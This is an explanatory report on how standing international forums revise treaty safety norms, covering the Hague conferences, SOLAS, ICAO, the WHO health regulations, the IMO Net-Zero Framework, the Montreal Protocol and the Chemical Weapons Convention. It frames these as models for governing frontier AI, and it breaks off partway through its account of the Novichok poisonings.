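# Standing International Forums for Revising Safety Norms, and Their Use for Frontier AI

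## What a standing forum is and what it revises

A standing international forum is a body of states that meets at set intervals under a lasting mandate. Many such bodies maintain a safety norm, which is a shared rule of conduct meant to prevent serious harm, whether or not it is legally binding. States use these forums to update rules on ship construction, infectious disease or ozone-depleting chemicals as engineers and scientists learn more. Drafters write rules for the technology of their time, so the rules become outdated as technology changes.

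Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, is an extreme case. A few companies build these systems, mostly in the United States (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and China (including DeepSeek and Alibaba). A system at the frontier one year can be ordinary a year or two later, so a rule that names a fixed level of capability or computing power goes out of date just as quickly. Governments have discussed frontier AI at a series of summits since 2023, but a promise between states applies to a developer only if its government imposes it, usually through domestic law.

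### The default rule on amendment

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for changing a treaty. Under article 39, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement. Under article 40, every contracting state must be notified of a proposed amendment and may take part in negotiating it. Revision is slow and patchy because, under the same article, an amendment does not bind a party that does not join it. The old text still governs between a state that joined and one that did not.

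Suppose states A, B and C have a treaty capping a pollutant at 100 units, and A and B later accept an amendment lowering the cap to 50. The 50-unit cap now applies between A and B, while the 100-unit cap still applies between each of them and C. If state D joins afterwards without stating a different intention, it becomes a party to the amended treaty and also to the unamended one in its dealings with C. This arrangement is legally workable, but it is a poor result for a safety norm because C's pollution drifts over A and B whichever version applies.

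Article 41 offers a narrower route that lets two or more parties change the treaty among themselves alone. They may do so if the treaty allows it. If the treaty is silent, they may do so only if the change leaves the other parties' rights and duties intact and does not undercut the purpose of the treaty as a whole.

These are defaults that a treaty can override. Article 11 is just as flexible about how a state consents to be bound, allowing signature, ratification (a formal act of acceptance, often after a vote in the legislature) or "any other means if so agreed". The faster procedures in international safety law rely on this flexibility. One of them is tacit acceptance, in which a change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. A state under such a procedure has still consented, but it did so earlier, when it joined the treaty containing the procedure. For this reason, Karen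 Scott argues in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law* that such innovations do not depart significantly from the traditional principle of consent, though she also asks whether they should.

### Forums, conferences, organisations and dialogues

The closest legal term for a standing forum is "Conference of States Parties". The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, defined it as a meeting of a treaty's parties to review or implement the treaty, except where they act as members of an organ of an international organisation. The definition appears in conclusions that the UN General Assembly attached to *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019). Fitzmaurice (2023), in *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty*, traces the model to the environmental treaties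 that followed the 1972 Stockholm conference. These conferences usually meet every one or two years. A bureau can act for them between sessions, and they can set up smaller bodies for science, finance or compliance.

Unlike a standing forum, a one-off conference dissolves once it has settled a text and the delegates have signed. The Ramsar Convention on wetlands has had both kinds of conference. As Fitzmaurice recounts, it originally provided only for advisory conferences "as the necessity arises". The parties later amended it to create a conference with the continuing task of overseeing and promoting the treaty's implementation.

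An international organisation is larger than a forum and has a founding treaty, a secretariat and organs that can act in its name. A standing forum may sit inside such an organisation, as the shipping forum does inside the International Maritime Organization, or outside any, as most environmental conferences do. In either case, it counts as a standing forum if states meet there on a schedule and can change a text. A regular dialogue in which officials exchange views without agreeing on a text does not qualify, because the next meeting has nothing to revise.

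### The Hague Peace Conferences

The Hague Peace Conferences are a hard case because their participants took the series for a standing forum. In 1899, delegations from 26 states met at The Hague at the invitation of Tsar Nicholas II of Russia. They failed to limit armaments, which was his purpose in calling them, but according to Baker (2009), in *Hague Peace Conferences (1899 and 1907)*, they produced three conventions and three declarations and provided for a second meeting. That meeting, in 1907, drew 43 delegations by Baker's count and produced thirteen conventions. Three of these revised the conventions of 1899, so the series did revise its own rules once.

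The American delegation to the 1907 Hague conference was instructed to seek further conferences at fixed periods, with a mechanism for calling them "without awaiting any new and specific initiative" from any power. The *Final Act of the Second Peace Conference* (1907) only recommends a third conference, after an interval similar to that between the first two and "at a date to be fixed by common agreement between the Powers". It adds that a preparatory committee would be "very desirable" about two years beforehand. James Brown Scott, an American lawyer who had worked with the delegation, nonetheless wrote in his introduction to Joseph Choate's *The Two Hague Conferences* (1913) that this compromise had made the conference "a permanent international institution". Choate, who had led the delegation, conceded in the same book that no power had a duty to call the next one.

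An eight-year interval would have put the third Hague conference in 1915. In February 1914 Francis Acland, Britain's under-secretary for foreign affairs, told Parliament that a meeting in 1915 was already impossible because nobody had formed the committee. The powers had not agreed in 1907 on who should appoint it, and they still had not, according to *Hague Conference* in Hansard, the official record of debates. Later that month, the government said it thought it undesirable to take the initiative itself, because its earlier suggestions had failed and it had not ratified some of the 1907 agreements (Hansard, 1914). A Dutch invitation arrived at the end of June, proposing that the committee meet on 1 June 1915. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, explained on 14 July that the conference itself should then follow no sooner than two years later (Hansard, 1914). War broke out in Europe within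 weeks, and the third conference never met.

Baker attributes the failure to the forces that led to the war, and no procedure would have brought the great powers together in 1915. But the timetable had already slipped by at least two years while Europe was still at peace, because each conference depended on some government choosing to call it. A sentence in the Final Act could have removed that dependence.

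The 1899 conference's five-year ban on dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons shows the consequences. To allow for invention, the drafters extended the ban to "other new methods of a similar nature", in the ICRC's text of *Declaration (IV,1)*. The ban lapsed in September 1905 with no conference in session to renew it. By 1907 flying had advanced, and many states, especially the great powers, were less willing to give it up as a weapon. The second conference renewed the ban until the third conference met. A historical note to the *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, draws the odd conclusion that the ban is formally still in force. Of the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified the renewed ban; France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not. Advances in the technology had made the old wording inadequate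 and had also given states a reason not to agree to any wording.

### Revising, reinterpreting, adding and replacing

Revising a rule means changing its wording. For example, delegates at the 1907 Hague Peace Conference could not agree on a permanent ban on bombing from the air, so they added "by whatever means" to the existing article against bombarding undefended towns, which extended it to aircraft.

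Parties reinterpret a rule when they agree on its meaning without changing its words. A European protocol on sulphur pollution required its parties to cut emissions by at least 30% by 1993 but did not make clear what should happen afterwards. Its governing body reached a "common understanding" that parties must keep emissions at the lower level or reduce them further. Fitzmaurice cites the view that this interpretation, and a similar one for nitrogen oxides, seriously affected which states counted as breaking the rules.

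Reinterpretation can open the way for an amendment. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste requires three-fourths of the parties to accept an amendment before it takes effect, but its wording didn't specify whether to count the parties at the time of adoption or the current parties. If a treaty had 80 parties when they adopted an amendment and has 160 now, the threshold is 60 on the first reading and 120 on the second. In 2011 the Basel parties chose the first reading and noted that this did not require any party to ratify the amendment then pending.

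The method has limits. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, parties who agree on a treaty's meaning are presumed to intend to interpret it rather than amend it, and states have not generally recognised a power to amend a treaty by practice alone. Fitzmaurice admits that interpretation and amendment are in some cases almost impossible to tell apart. She also endorses the lawyer Lukasz Gruszczynski's argument that the tobacco-control convention's conference may take decisions "necessary to promote its effective implementation", by a three-fourths vote if need be, but that those decisions cannot create binding duties without an explicit grant of power.

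States can add to a rule by adopting a new instrument, such as a protocol, alongside the old one. A state can decline the addition and remain in the parent treaty. Under the Paris Agreement, for example, the climate convention's conference also serves as the agreement's meeting, and states that joined only the convention take part as observers. States can replace a rule by concluding a new treaty on the same subject. A state that stays with the old treaty remains bound by that treaty alone, so replacement, like amendment, can leave different states bound by different rules.

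### From proposal to entry into force

A change that creates new treaty obligations passes through four steps, whichever course states choose. The table gives the Vienna Convention's default rule for each step, but a treaty can set a different one.

| Step | What happens | Default rule | How a state can refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | A party puts forward a change | All contracting states get notice and a part in deciding what to do about it (article 40) | Oppose opening negotiations |
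| Adoption | The forum settles the text | Consent of all the drafting states or, at an international conference, two-thirds of those present and voting (article 9) | Vote against, or object where the forum works by consensus |
| Acceptance | Each state agrees to be bound | Signature, ratification or another agreed means (articles 11 to 16) | Do nothing |
| Entry into force | The change begins to bind the states that accepted it | As the text provides; otherwise once every negotiating state has consented (article 24) | Help keep acceptances below the threshold |

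People most often confuse adoption with entry into force. A forum can adopt a text that binds nobody. A government can also vote for a text and never accept it, which is the easiest of the four refusals because it requires no public act. A state that has signed subject to ratification does have one light duty. Under article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it must not defeat the treaty's purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join.

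A state's failure to ratify one set of rules can make it harder for that state to propose new ones, as Britain found in 1914. Its delegates had helped to settle the texts of 1907, but the government could not ratify what the conference had decided without the Naval Prize Bill, which failed in Parliament. Acland gave this as a reason why Britain could hardly initiate the next conference.

### Four questions for any forum

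Standing forums differ in many details of procedure, but four differences determine whether a norm keeps up with its subject: what text the forum maintains, what triggers a revision, whose consent a change needs, and what happens to a state that refuses the change.

The Hague series had a substantial text, made up of conventions on the peaceful settlement of disputes and on war by land and sea, and declarations on particular weapons. A conference met when states were invited to one, which required a willing host and a peaceful year. The second conference had to wait for the end of the Russo-Japanese War. States had to consent twice. Choate describes a diplomatic body that proceeded by unanimity, after which each state decided under its own constitution whether to approve the conventions. A state that refused was not bound, and its refusal could weaken the rule for states that had accepted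 it. The 1907 balloon ban, for example, applied only in a war between states that had accepted it, according to the treaty text held by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1910).

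## Rules that take effect unless enough states object

Tacit acceptance counts a state's silence as consent to a treaty amendment, which reverses the default rule of treaty law. The best-known treaty to use it is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, or SOLAS, which covers matters such as hull construction, fire protection and lifeboats. States wrote the first version after the Titanic sank, and the current version dates from 1974. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, maintains it.

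### Why shipping gave up waiting for ratification

Under the older procedure in the 1960 version of SOLAS, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. According to IMO's *Conventions*, states adopted amendments in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force. The binding text stayed the same while ships were changing quickly.

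As membership grew, the two-thirds rule usually meant that amending a convention took more acceptances than bringing it into force had. According to the text in the maritime law database i-law, the 1974 convention needed only 25 states to enter into force, provided that together they had at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. With 150 parties, a two-thirds rule would require 100 acceptances to change the specification of a fire door.

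Inertia probably delayed the 1960s amendments more than opposition did. In 1974 delegates put all of them into a new convention, which states ratified. Governments seem to have been willing to go through the formalities for a whole treaty but not for six sets of technical corrections.

An earlier SOLAS amendment article, also held by i-law, already let a state exempt itself from a change by declaring that it did not accept it. The 1974 version changed how the forum counted states that neither accepted nor objected.

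### How article VIII works

A proposed SOLAS amendment goes to all IMO members and all parties to the convention at least six months before IMO's Maritime Safety Committee considers it. Parties that are not IMO members can take part in the committee's proceedings on the amendment. Adoption requires a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, and at least a third of all parties must be present.

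A waiting period then begins. It lasts two years unless the committee sets a different length, which cannot be less than one year. The amendment fails if, during that period, objections come from either

- more than one-third of the parties, or
- parties whose merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage.

If neither happens, the amendment counts as accepted and enters into force six months later for every party except those that objected and have not withdrawn their objection. Instead of objecting, a party can give notice that it will delay applying the amendment by up to a year.

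Suppose there are 150 parties. After an amendment is adopted, 40 accept it in writing, 20 with small fleets object in writing, and 90 do nothing. Under the 1960 rule, the amendment needs 100 acceptances, so it binds nobody. Under article VIII, it would take 51 objections to stop the amendment, so it binds the 130 states that did not object.

The second threshold protects the states where shipowners register their ships, because a few of them could account for half of world tonnage while making up far less than a third of the parties. A state with a lot of seaborne trade but a small fleet lacks this influence, which matters for the Net-Zero Framework, discussed below.

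Ships carry certificates showing that they meet the convention's standards, and other parties normally have to honour them. But if a state objects to an amendment, parties that accepted it need not honour that state's certificates on the matters the amendment covers. The objection exempts the state from the amendment, but this may be of little use to a shipowner whose vessels call at foreign ports.

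The procedure covers most of the annex, where the technical rules are. Amendments to the convention's articles or to the annex's first chapter, on general provisions for surveys and certificates, still need express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, so the forum cannot use tacit acceptance to loosen the rules on tacit acceptance. A state that joins the convention after the parties have accepted an amendment joins the amended version, which avoids some of the patchwork of versions that the Vienna Convention's default rules produce.

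### The record since 1974

IMO says an amendment usually takes 18 to 24 months to enter into force. The first set under the new procedure took longer, from its adoption by the committee in November 1981 until September 1984. According to a table kept by the Hong Kong Marine Department, the sets that the committee adopted between December 2010 and May 2014 each took effect 19 or 20 months after adoption.

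The 74th entry in the same table covers changes that took effect in January 2016. The number of entries is only a rough count of amendments, because some entries change the 1978 and 1988 protocols to SOLAS instead of the convention itself, and a single entry can rewrite parts of several chapters. Still, dozens of amendments have taken effect, compared with none for the 1960 convention.

Governments later limited how often SOLAS amendments take effect, so that shipyards and owners would not constantly have to adjust to new rules. Under guidance that the Maritime Safety Committee issued in 2014, amendments normally take effect together every four years (2016, 2020, 2024 and so on). An amendment that misses one date can wait years for the next, though the committee may make exceptions. Even without that wait, an amendment takes about 18 months from adoption to take effect, which is short for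 a treaty but long for frontier AI.

### Aviation: comply or report a difference

The Chicago Convention of 1944, which founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), has an older and looser version of the same idea. Article 37 commits states to the highest practicable uniformity in matters such as airworthiness, pilot licensing and air traffic control. It gives ICAO the job of adopting and amending standards for these matters, which are set out in annexes to the convention.

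ICAO's Council, a few dozen states elected by the full membership, can change an annex by a two-thirds vote under article 90. The change then goes to all the contracting states and becomes effective within three months, or after a longer period if the Council sets one, unless a majority of them register disapproval. ICAO has 193 member states, so 97 would have to disapprove to stop a change, and most of those 97 would have had no vote in the Council.

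Article 38 makes this tolerable. A state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard, or considers a different rule necessary, must notify ICAO of the difference. It has sixty days to do so after an amendment, and the Council then informs the other states. A SOLAS party can escape an amendment only by objecting during the waiting period, whereas an ICAO member can also depart from a standard later if it reports doing so.

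An ICAO standard is therefore not strictly binding, but a state that departs from one still faces consequences. Under article 33, other states need not recognise its aircraft and crew certificates if the requirements behind them are less strict than the ICAO minimum. National differences are not allowed over the high seas, where article 12 applies the rules made under the convention.

The arrangement depends on honest reporting. If a state doesn't follow a standard and doesn't report the difference, pilots and other regulators will assume that it complies, which is worse for safety than a published exception. ICAO's assembly has repeatedly urged members to report their differences, which suggests that many have not.

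### Health: reject and stay out

The World Health Organization's version makes it easiest for a state to opt out. The World Health Assembly, where all members sit, adopts regulations. Under article 22 of the WHO Constitution, these come into force after due notice for every member except those that reject them or enter reservations within the stated period. No number of rejections stops the regulations from taking effect for the other members.

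The main rules adopted under this power are the International Health Regulations, which require states to report dangerous outbreaks and limit what they may do to travellers and trade in response. On 1 June 2024, after two years of negotiation prompted by the COVID-19 pandemic, the Assembly adopted a large set of amendments by consensus. The amendments created a new level of alert called a "pandemic emergency", a committee to help states carry out the regulations, and a mechanism to coordinate finance for poorer countries.

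The WHO notified governments of the amendments on 19 September 2024. They had ten months to reject the amendments, which entered into force on 19 September 2025. The Assembly had set this timetable in a 2022 amendment, which cut the period for rejection from eighteen months to ten and the wait for entry into force from two years to one. Four states, including New Zealand and the Netherlands, had rejected that amendment, so the longer timetable still applied to them.

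The United States rejected the 2024 amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that the changes threatened national sovereignty and had gone through without enough public input. Israel and Italy also rejected them. The American government had already announced that it was leaving the WHO, but it pointed out that the amendments would still have become binding on it without a rejection, because they bind every state that does not object in time.

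The amendments took effect on schedule for the states that accepted them, despite the loss of a major state, but they did nothing to keep that state in. Article 22 has no counterpart to the certificates that make opting out awkward for a shipping or aviation state. A virus can also spread from a country whether or not that country has accepted a reporting duty.

| | SOLAS annex | ICAO annexes | International Health Regulations |
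| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who adopts a change | Two-thirds of parties voting in the enlarged committee | Two-thirds of the Council | The World Health Assembly, by simple majority if it comes to a vote |
| What stops it for everyone | Objections from over a third of parties, or from parties with half of world tonnage | Disapproval by a majority of states | Nothing, once adopted |
| How one state avoids it | Objects before the deadline | Notifies a difference | Rejects it or enters a reservation before the deadline |
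| What avoidance costs | Others may disregard its certificates on that matter | Others may refuse certificates below the minimum | No penalty in the regulations |

### A contested rule: the Net-Zero Framework

In all three systems, tacit acceptance keeps a rule from being held up by states that simply fail to act on it. The Net-Zero Framework, a plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions from shipping, instead faced opposition from states that were determined to stop it.

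The framework would be a new chapter in an annex to MARPOL, the IMO's convention on pollution from ships. It would apply to oceangoing ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85% of shipping's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). Each year these ships would have to burn fuel with lower emissions per unit of energy, measured against two targets, one stricter than the other. A ship that missed them would buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping. Most of the opposition is to this charge.

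In April 2025 the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, according to Green Award's *MEPC 83* (2025). *IMO Global Net-Zero Framework (NZF) takes shape* (2025), a statement by INTERTANKO, the association of independent tanker owners, described the vote as a move away from the IMO's habit of building consensus and noted that the United States was absent. The United States had withdrawn from the session two days before it ended.

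Approval allowed the IMO to circulate the text for adoption at a special session in October, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83), 7 to 11 April 2025* (2025), but did not bind anyone. Under article 16 of MARPOL, adoption requires two-thirds of the parties present and voting. The period for objections starts only after adoption and lasts at least ten months. The thresholds for blocking the rules are close to those in SOLAS: a third of the parties, or parties with half of world tonnage. The rules enter into force six months after the objection period ends. Adoption in October 2025 would have put them in force in March 2027.

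### The threats and the October vote

The American campaign against the framework began before the April vote and grew more specific. According to *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025), by the American law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the United States warned of "reciprocal measures" in April, four departments issued a joint statement in August, and a list of penalties followed just before the October session. Shipping Telegraph's *US to take action against ships, seafarers, flags* reports that the list included visa restrictions, commercial penalties, sanctions on officials, and extra port fees for ships owned, operated or flagged by countries that supported the framework. The government was also considering closing American ports to ships registered in those countries. On 16 October, during the session, President Trump wrote that the United States would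 not adhere to the "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping" in any way.

At the session, the dispute centered on whether to use tacit acceptance. When the committee adopts an amendment, MARPOL allows it to require express acceptance instead, by two-thirds of the parties, together holding at least half of world tonnage. Riviera Maritime Media's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed requiring express acceptance. BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association, says that many states supported the proposal while others insisted on the usual procedure.

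Under tacit acceptance, opponents of an amendment have to persuade registries with half of the world's fleet to object. Express acceptance instead requires supporters to persuade registries with half of the fleet, along with two-thirds of the parties, to accept. A large registry that stays silent to avoid trouble with either side therefore helps the supporters under tacit acceptance and the opponents under express acceptance. The Ammonia Energy Association's *IMO* notes that the IMO itself has indicated that express acceptance rarely succeeds, as the 1960 SOLAS amendments also showed.

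The committee never settled the point. On 17 October it voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the decision for a year. Accounts differ on who proposed this. Ship & Bunker's *IMO's MEPC Meeting Votes to Delay Adoption of Net-Zero Framework* reports that Singapore moved the delay and Saudi Arabia called for the vote. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* attributes the suggestion to the IMO's secretariat. It also reports that many countries that voted for delay had not declared a position on the framework. The 57 votes are therefore a poor measure of how many states opposed the framework.

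### Why the opponents fought at adoption

The opponents' position was strongest before adoption. If 106 parties had voted on the framework itself, 36 votes against would have defeated it. The adjournment needed more than 36 votes, but it could attract states that did not want to vote against the framework. After adoption, every undecided or frightened government that stayed silent would have counted as accepting it.

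MARPOL also lets any party declare that an amendment will not bind it without its express approval. The United States could have used this to exempt its own ships from the framework, though foreign ports could still have applied the rules to them. An exemption would not have addressed Trump's complaint about prices for American consumers, because most of the goods they import by sea arrive on foreign-registered ships, which would still have been charged. The American fleet is also far too small to count for much towards the tonnage threshold. A state in this position gains little from opting out and has a strong reason to stop the amendment from being adopted.

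The tonnage threshold also worried the supporters. The Maritime Executive reports that they risked winning without "sufficient authority", since states with more than half of registered tonnage could still object afterwards. After a narrow victory, a few large registries might have faced a year of pressure. It is hard to say how much the threats changed votes in October, because no government has an interest in admitting that it gave way.

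The October package also included a less controversial measure, a zone in the North-East Atlantic with stricter limits on sulphur and nitrogen oxides. DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* lists it among the amendments that had not been adopted when the session broke off. The same committee adopted the zone without trouble at its spring 2026 meeting, and the National Law Review (2026) gives its entry into force as 1 September 2027. That is sixteen months after adoption, the shortest time that MARPOL's tacit procedure normally allows.

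### The second delay and the weaker text

The year's delay did not produce agreement. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop the entire framework. *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) reports that at the spring meeting a large bloc including the EU, Britain and Canada defended the charge on emissions, while a bloc of similar size wanted to reopen the text. The State Department counted Liberia and Panama among the states that supported considering rival proposals. Both run very large ship registries, so their position matters for the tonnage threshold as well as the vote.

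A working group with nearly 1,400 registered participants met from 23 to 27 November but failed to settle the differences. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that several delegations now argued a mandatory contribution did not belong in that annex of MARPOL. According to BIMCO, the IMO's lawyers had earlier advised that the parties could put it there if they chose.

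The special session was due to resume and vote on 4 December 2026, but on 30 November the IMO gave that day to the committee's regular session. The IMO had circulated the amendments for adoption only at the special session, so the change removed any chance of a vote. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, defended the choice when the meeting closed. According to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026), he said that member states wanted a compromise and that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification.

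He had a point, because the framework needs national authorities to check fuel and register each ship's compliance, and a government that lost the vote might do this badly or not at all. But the IMO's rules do not require unanimity, and waiting for it gives the states that threatened retaliation much of what they wanted. The World Resources Institute, a research group that favours the framework, claims in its statement *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) that most countries still backed the core design and that "a handful" prevented progress. Schuler describes a closer split in May.

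The committee did agree on an outline for a replacement, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) examines. It differs from the approved framework in these ways:

- A single target for cutting the emissions intensity of fuel replaces the two targets. It would split into two later, at a date that the outline leaves open, and the size of the cuts is open too.
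- A shipping company could comply by investing in projects to clean up shipping, possibly for a profit, instead of paying into the fund. The idea comes from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq.
- Ships would start complying in 2030, two years later than under the approved text.

A delegate told Carbon Brief that nobody really knew how the investment option would work, and that small island states would probably be the last to benefit. In a statement attached to the draft, Tonga warned that the draft only put off the major fights until the next session. Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, talked of going to the International Court of Justice.

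Even a deal in London that week would not have allowed immediate adoption, because substantive changes to a text have to circulate for another six months, as Dominguez explained in Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026). If the committee approves a new text in April 2027, it could adopt it in October, according to Arab News. The rules would then take effect in early 2029, after sixteen months of tacit acceptance. Negotiators would have taken thirty months to get from the first approved draft to an adopted text, nearly twice as long as the tacit acceptance period.

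## Technical annexes changed by decision of the parties

Part of the dispute over the Net-Zero Framework was whether a charge on emissions belonged in an annex to MARPOL. Treaty drafters often put a treaty's aim and main duties in its articles, which change slowly or never. They put lists, limits and dates in an annex, sometimes called a schedule, which the parties can change by a decision at one of their meetings. A state that ratifies such a treaty accepts the articles, the current annex and the procedure for changing the annex, so its legislature need not vote again when a number changes.

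Under SOLAS, a state that objects to a change in time is not bound by it. Some other treaties bind every party to a change in the annex, including those that opposed it. A government will accept this only if it can foresee roughly how much later decisions might burden it, so drafters limit which parts of the treaty the procedure can change.

### How the Montreal Protocol adjusts its controls

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its parties can tighten a restriction through an adjustment, which binds all of them without ratification. Under the current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), an adjustment takes four steps:

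1. **Assessment.** Article 6 requires the parties to assess the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, as set out in UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, a handbook from the UN's environment agency. Expert panels report beforehand on the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the technology and cost of replacements.
2. **Proposal.** The secretariat sends a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting.
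3. **Decision.** The parties must try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, they can vote. The proposal then needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries that have later deadlines under article 5 and a majority of the other parties.
4. **Effect.** The adjustment binds every party six months after the UN notifies them of it, unless the decision sets another date.

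Suppose 150 parties vote, 100 of which are developing countries. Two-thirds is 100 votes. If all the developing countries vote yes and the other 50 vote no, the proposal gets 100 votes but fails because none of the other 50 support it. If those 50 vote yes along with 50 developing countries, the proposal also gets 100 votes but fails because it is one vote short of a majority of developing countries.

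Under the original Protocol, the two-thirds majority had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. This favoured the heaviest users, much as the tonnage test in SOLAS favours large ship registries. The London Amendment of 1990 replaced this test with the double majority. Developing countries used little of these chemicals then, but their use was likely to grow, and the new rule let them block an adjustment as a group.

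A party cannot opt out of an adjustment without leaving the Protocol. Leaving would expose it to restrictions on trade with non-parties and, if it is a developing country, end its access to the Protocol's fund.

### CFCs from a half cut to a ban

The original wording, available in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), would have let countries keep consuming the main CFCs at half their 1986 rate. Two adjustments turned this into a ban. The table gives the limits for developed countries.

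| Text | Yearly CFC consumption allowed, compared with 1986 |
| --- | --- |
| Protocol of 1987 | 100% from mid-1989, 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
| London adjustment, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen adjustment, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

The ban therefore began more than two years before the original treaty would have required a 50% cut. The parties could still allow uses they agreed were essential, and developing countries had until 2010 to stop.

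The London meeting also shows how much time an adjustment saves. The parties adopted the adjustments on 29 June 1990, and these entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The same meeting adopted the London Amendment, which controlled further chemicals and needed ratification. Three years later, only 65 parties had ratified it.

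Some adjustments are too small for a legislature to take up. On 7 December 1995 the parties lowered developed countries' cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many uses and do less damage to ozone. Each country's cap was its 1989 HCFC consumption plus a percentage of its 1989 CFC consumption. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered that percentage from 3.1 to 2.8. For a country that had consumed 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1989, weighted by the harm they do to ozone, this reduced the cap by 300 tonnes. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) gave 5 August 1996 as the date the change would bind all parties.

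An adjustment can also loosen a control. HCFC consumption in developed countries had to end in 2020, apart from a small allowance until 2030 for servicing old refrigerators and air conditioners. In 2018 the parties extended the allowance to fire protection equipment, rocket engine manufacturing and sprays for treating burns.

### What an adjustment cannot do

An adjustment can change the amount and the date for a listed chemical but cannot add a chemical to the list. Under article 2(10), adding one requires an amendment. Amendments follow the procedure in the Protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, and bind only the states that accept them.

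The parties used the slower route in 2016 for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate but do not deplete ozone. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) contains the decision to adopt the amendment, which cites article 9 of the parent treaty. The amendment requires most developed countries to cut HFC consumption to 15% of a baseline by 2036. States that had joined the Protocol to protect the ozone layer had not agreed to this, so it was reasonable to ask for their consent again.

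By the end of 2018, the parties had adopted seven sets of adjustments and five amendments. At four meetings they adopted both. Three of those four amendments added new chemicals, and the other, in 1997, introduced licences for trade in chemicals already listed.

### The no-objection procedure for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion because it depends on why someone holds a chemical, not on the chemical's name. The convention's Annex on Chemicals is narrower in scope. Its three lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals states must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1, the strictest, covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or ingredients for them.

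The articles of the convention are very hard to amend. *Article XV* requires a special conference at which a majority of all the parties vote in favour and none vote against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* reports 193 parties in November 2026, so an amendment would need at least 97 votes in favour.

Changes to the Annex on Chemicals follow an easier procedure in the same article. A party sends its proposal to the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention. The director-general has 60 days to evaluate it. The Executive Council, made up of 41 elected states, then has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend adopting or rejecting it.

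All the parties then have 90 days to object to the recommendation. If none does, it stands. A single objection sends the proposal to the parties' next annual conference, which seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds vote. An approved change binds every party 180 days after the director-general notifies them.

A single objection is enough to stop automatic approval, whereas under SOLAS one state's objection can hardly ever stop an amendment. But the objecting state does not get the exemption it would get under SOLAS, and it can lose the vote at the conference.

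The procedure also covers administrative and technical changes to the convention's other annexes, except the rules for challenge inspections and parts of the annex on confidential information. In a challenge inspection, one state can demand a search of a site in another state at short notice. The excluded rules are highly technical, but a small change in them could expose a state's military secrets.

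### The Salisbury poisoning and two rival lists

Nobody changed the schedules for more than twenty years. One omission was the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), they kept the agents out of the treaty negotiations because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new kind of weapon. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011 but had no confirmed information on what the agents were (Kelle, 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*).

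On 4 March 2018, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. In late June Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent, and she died in early July.

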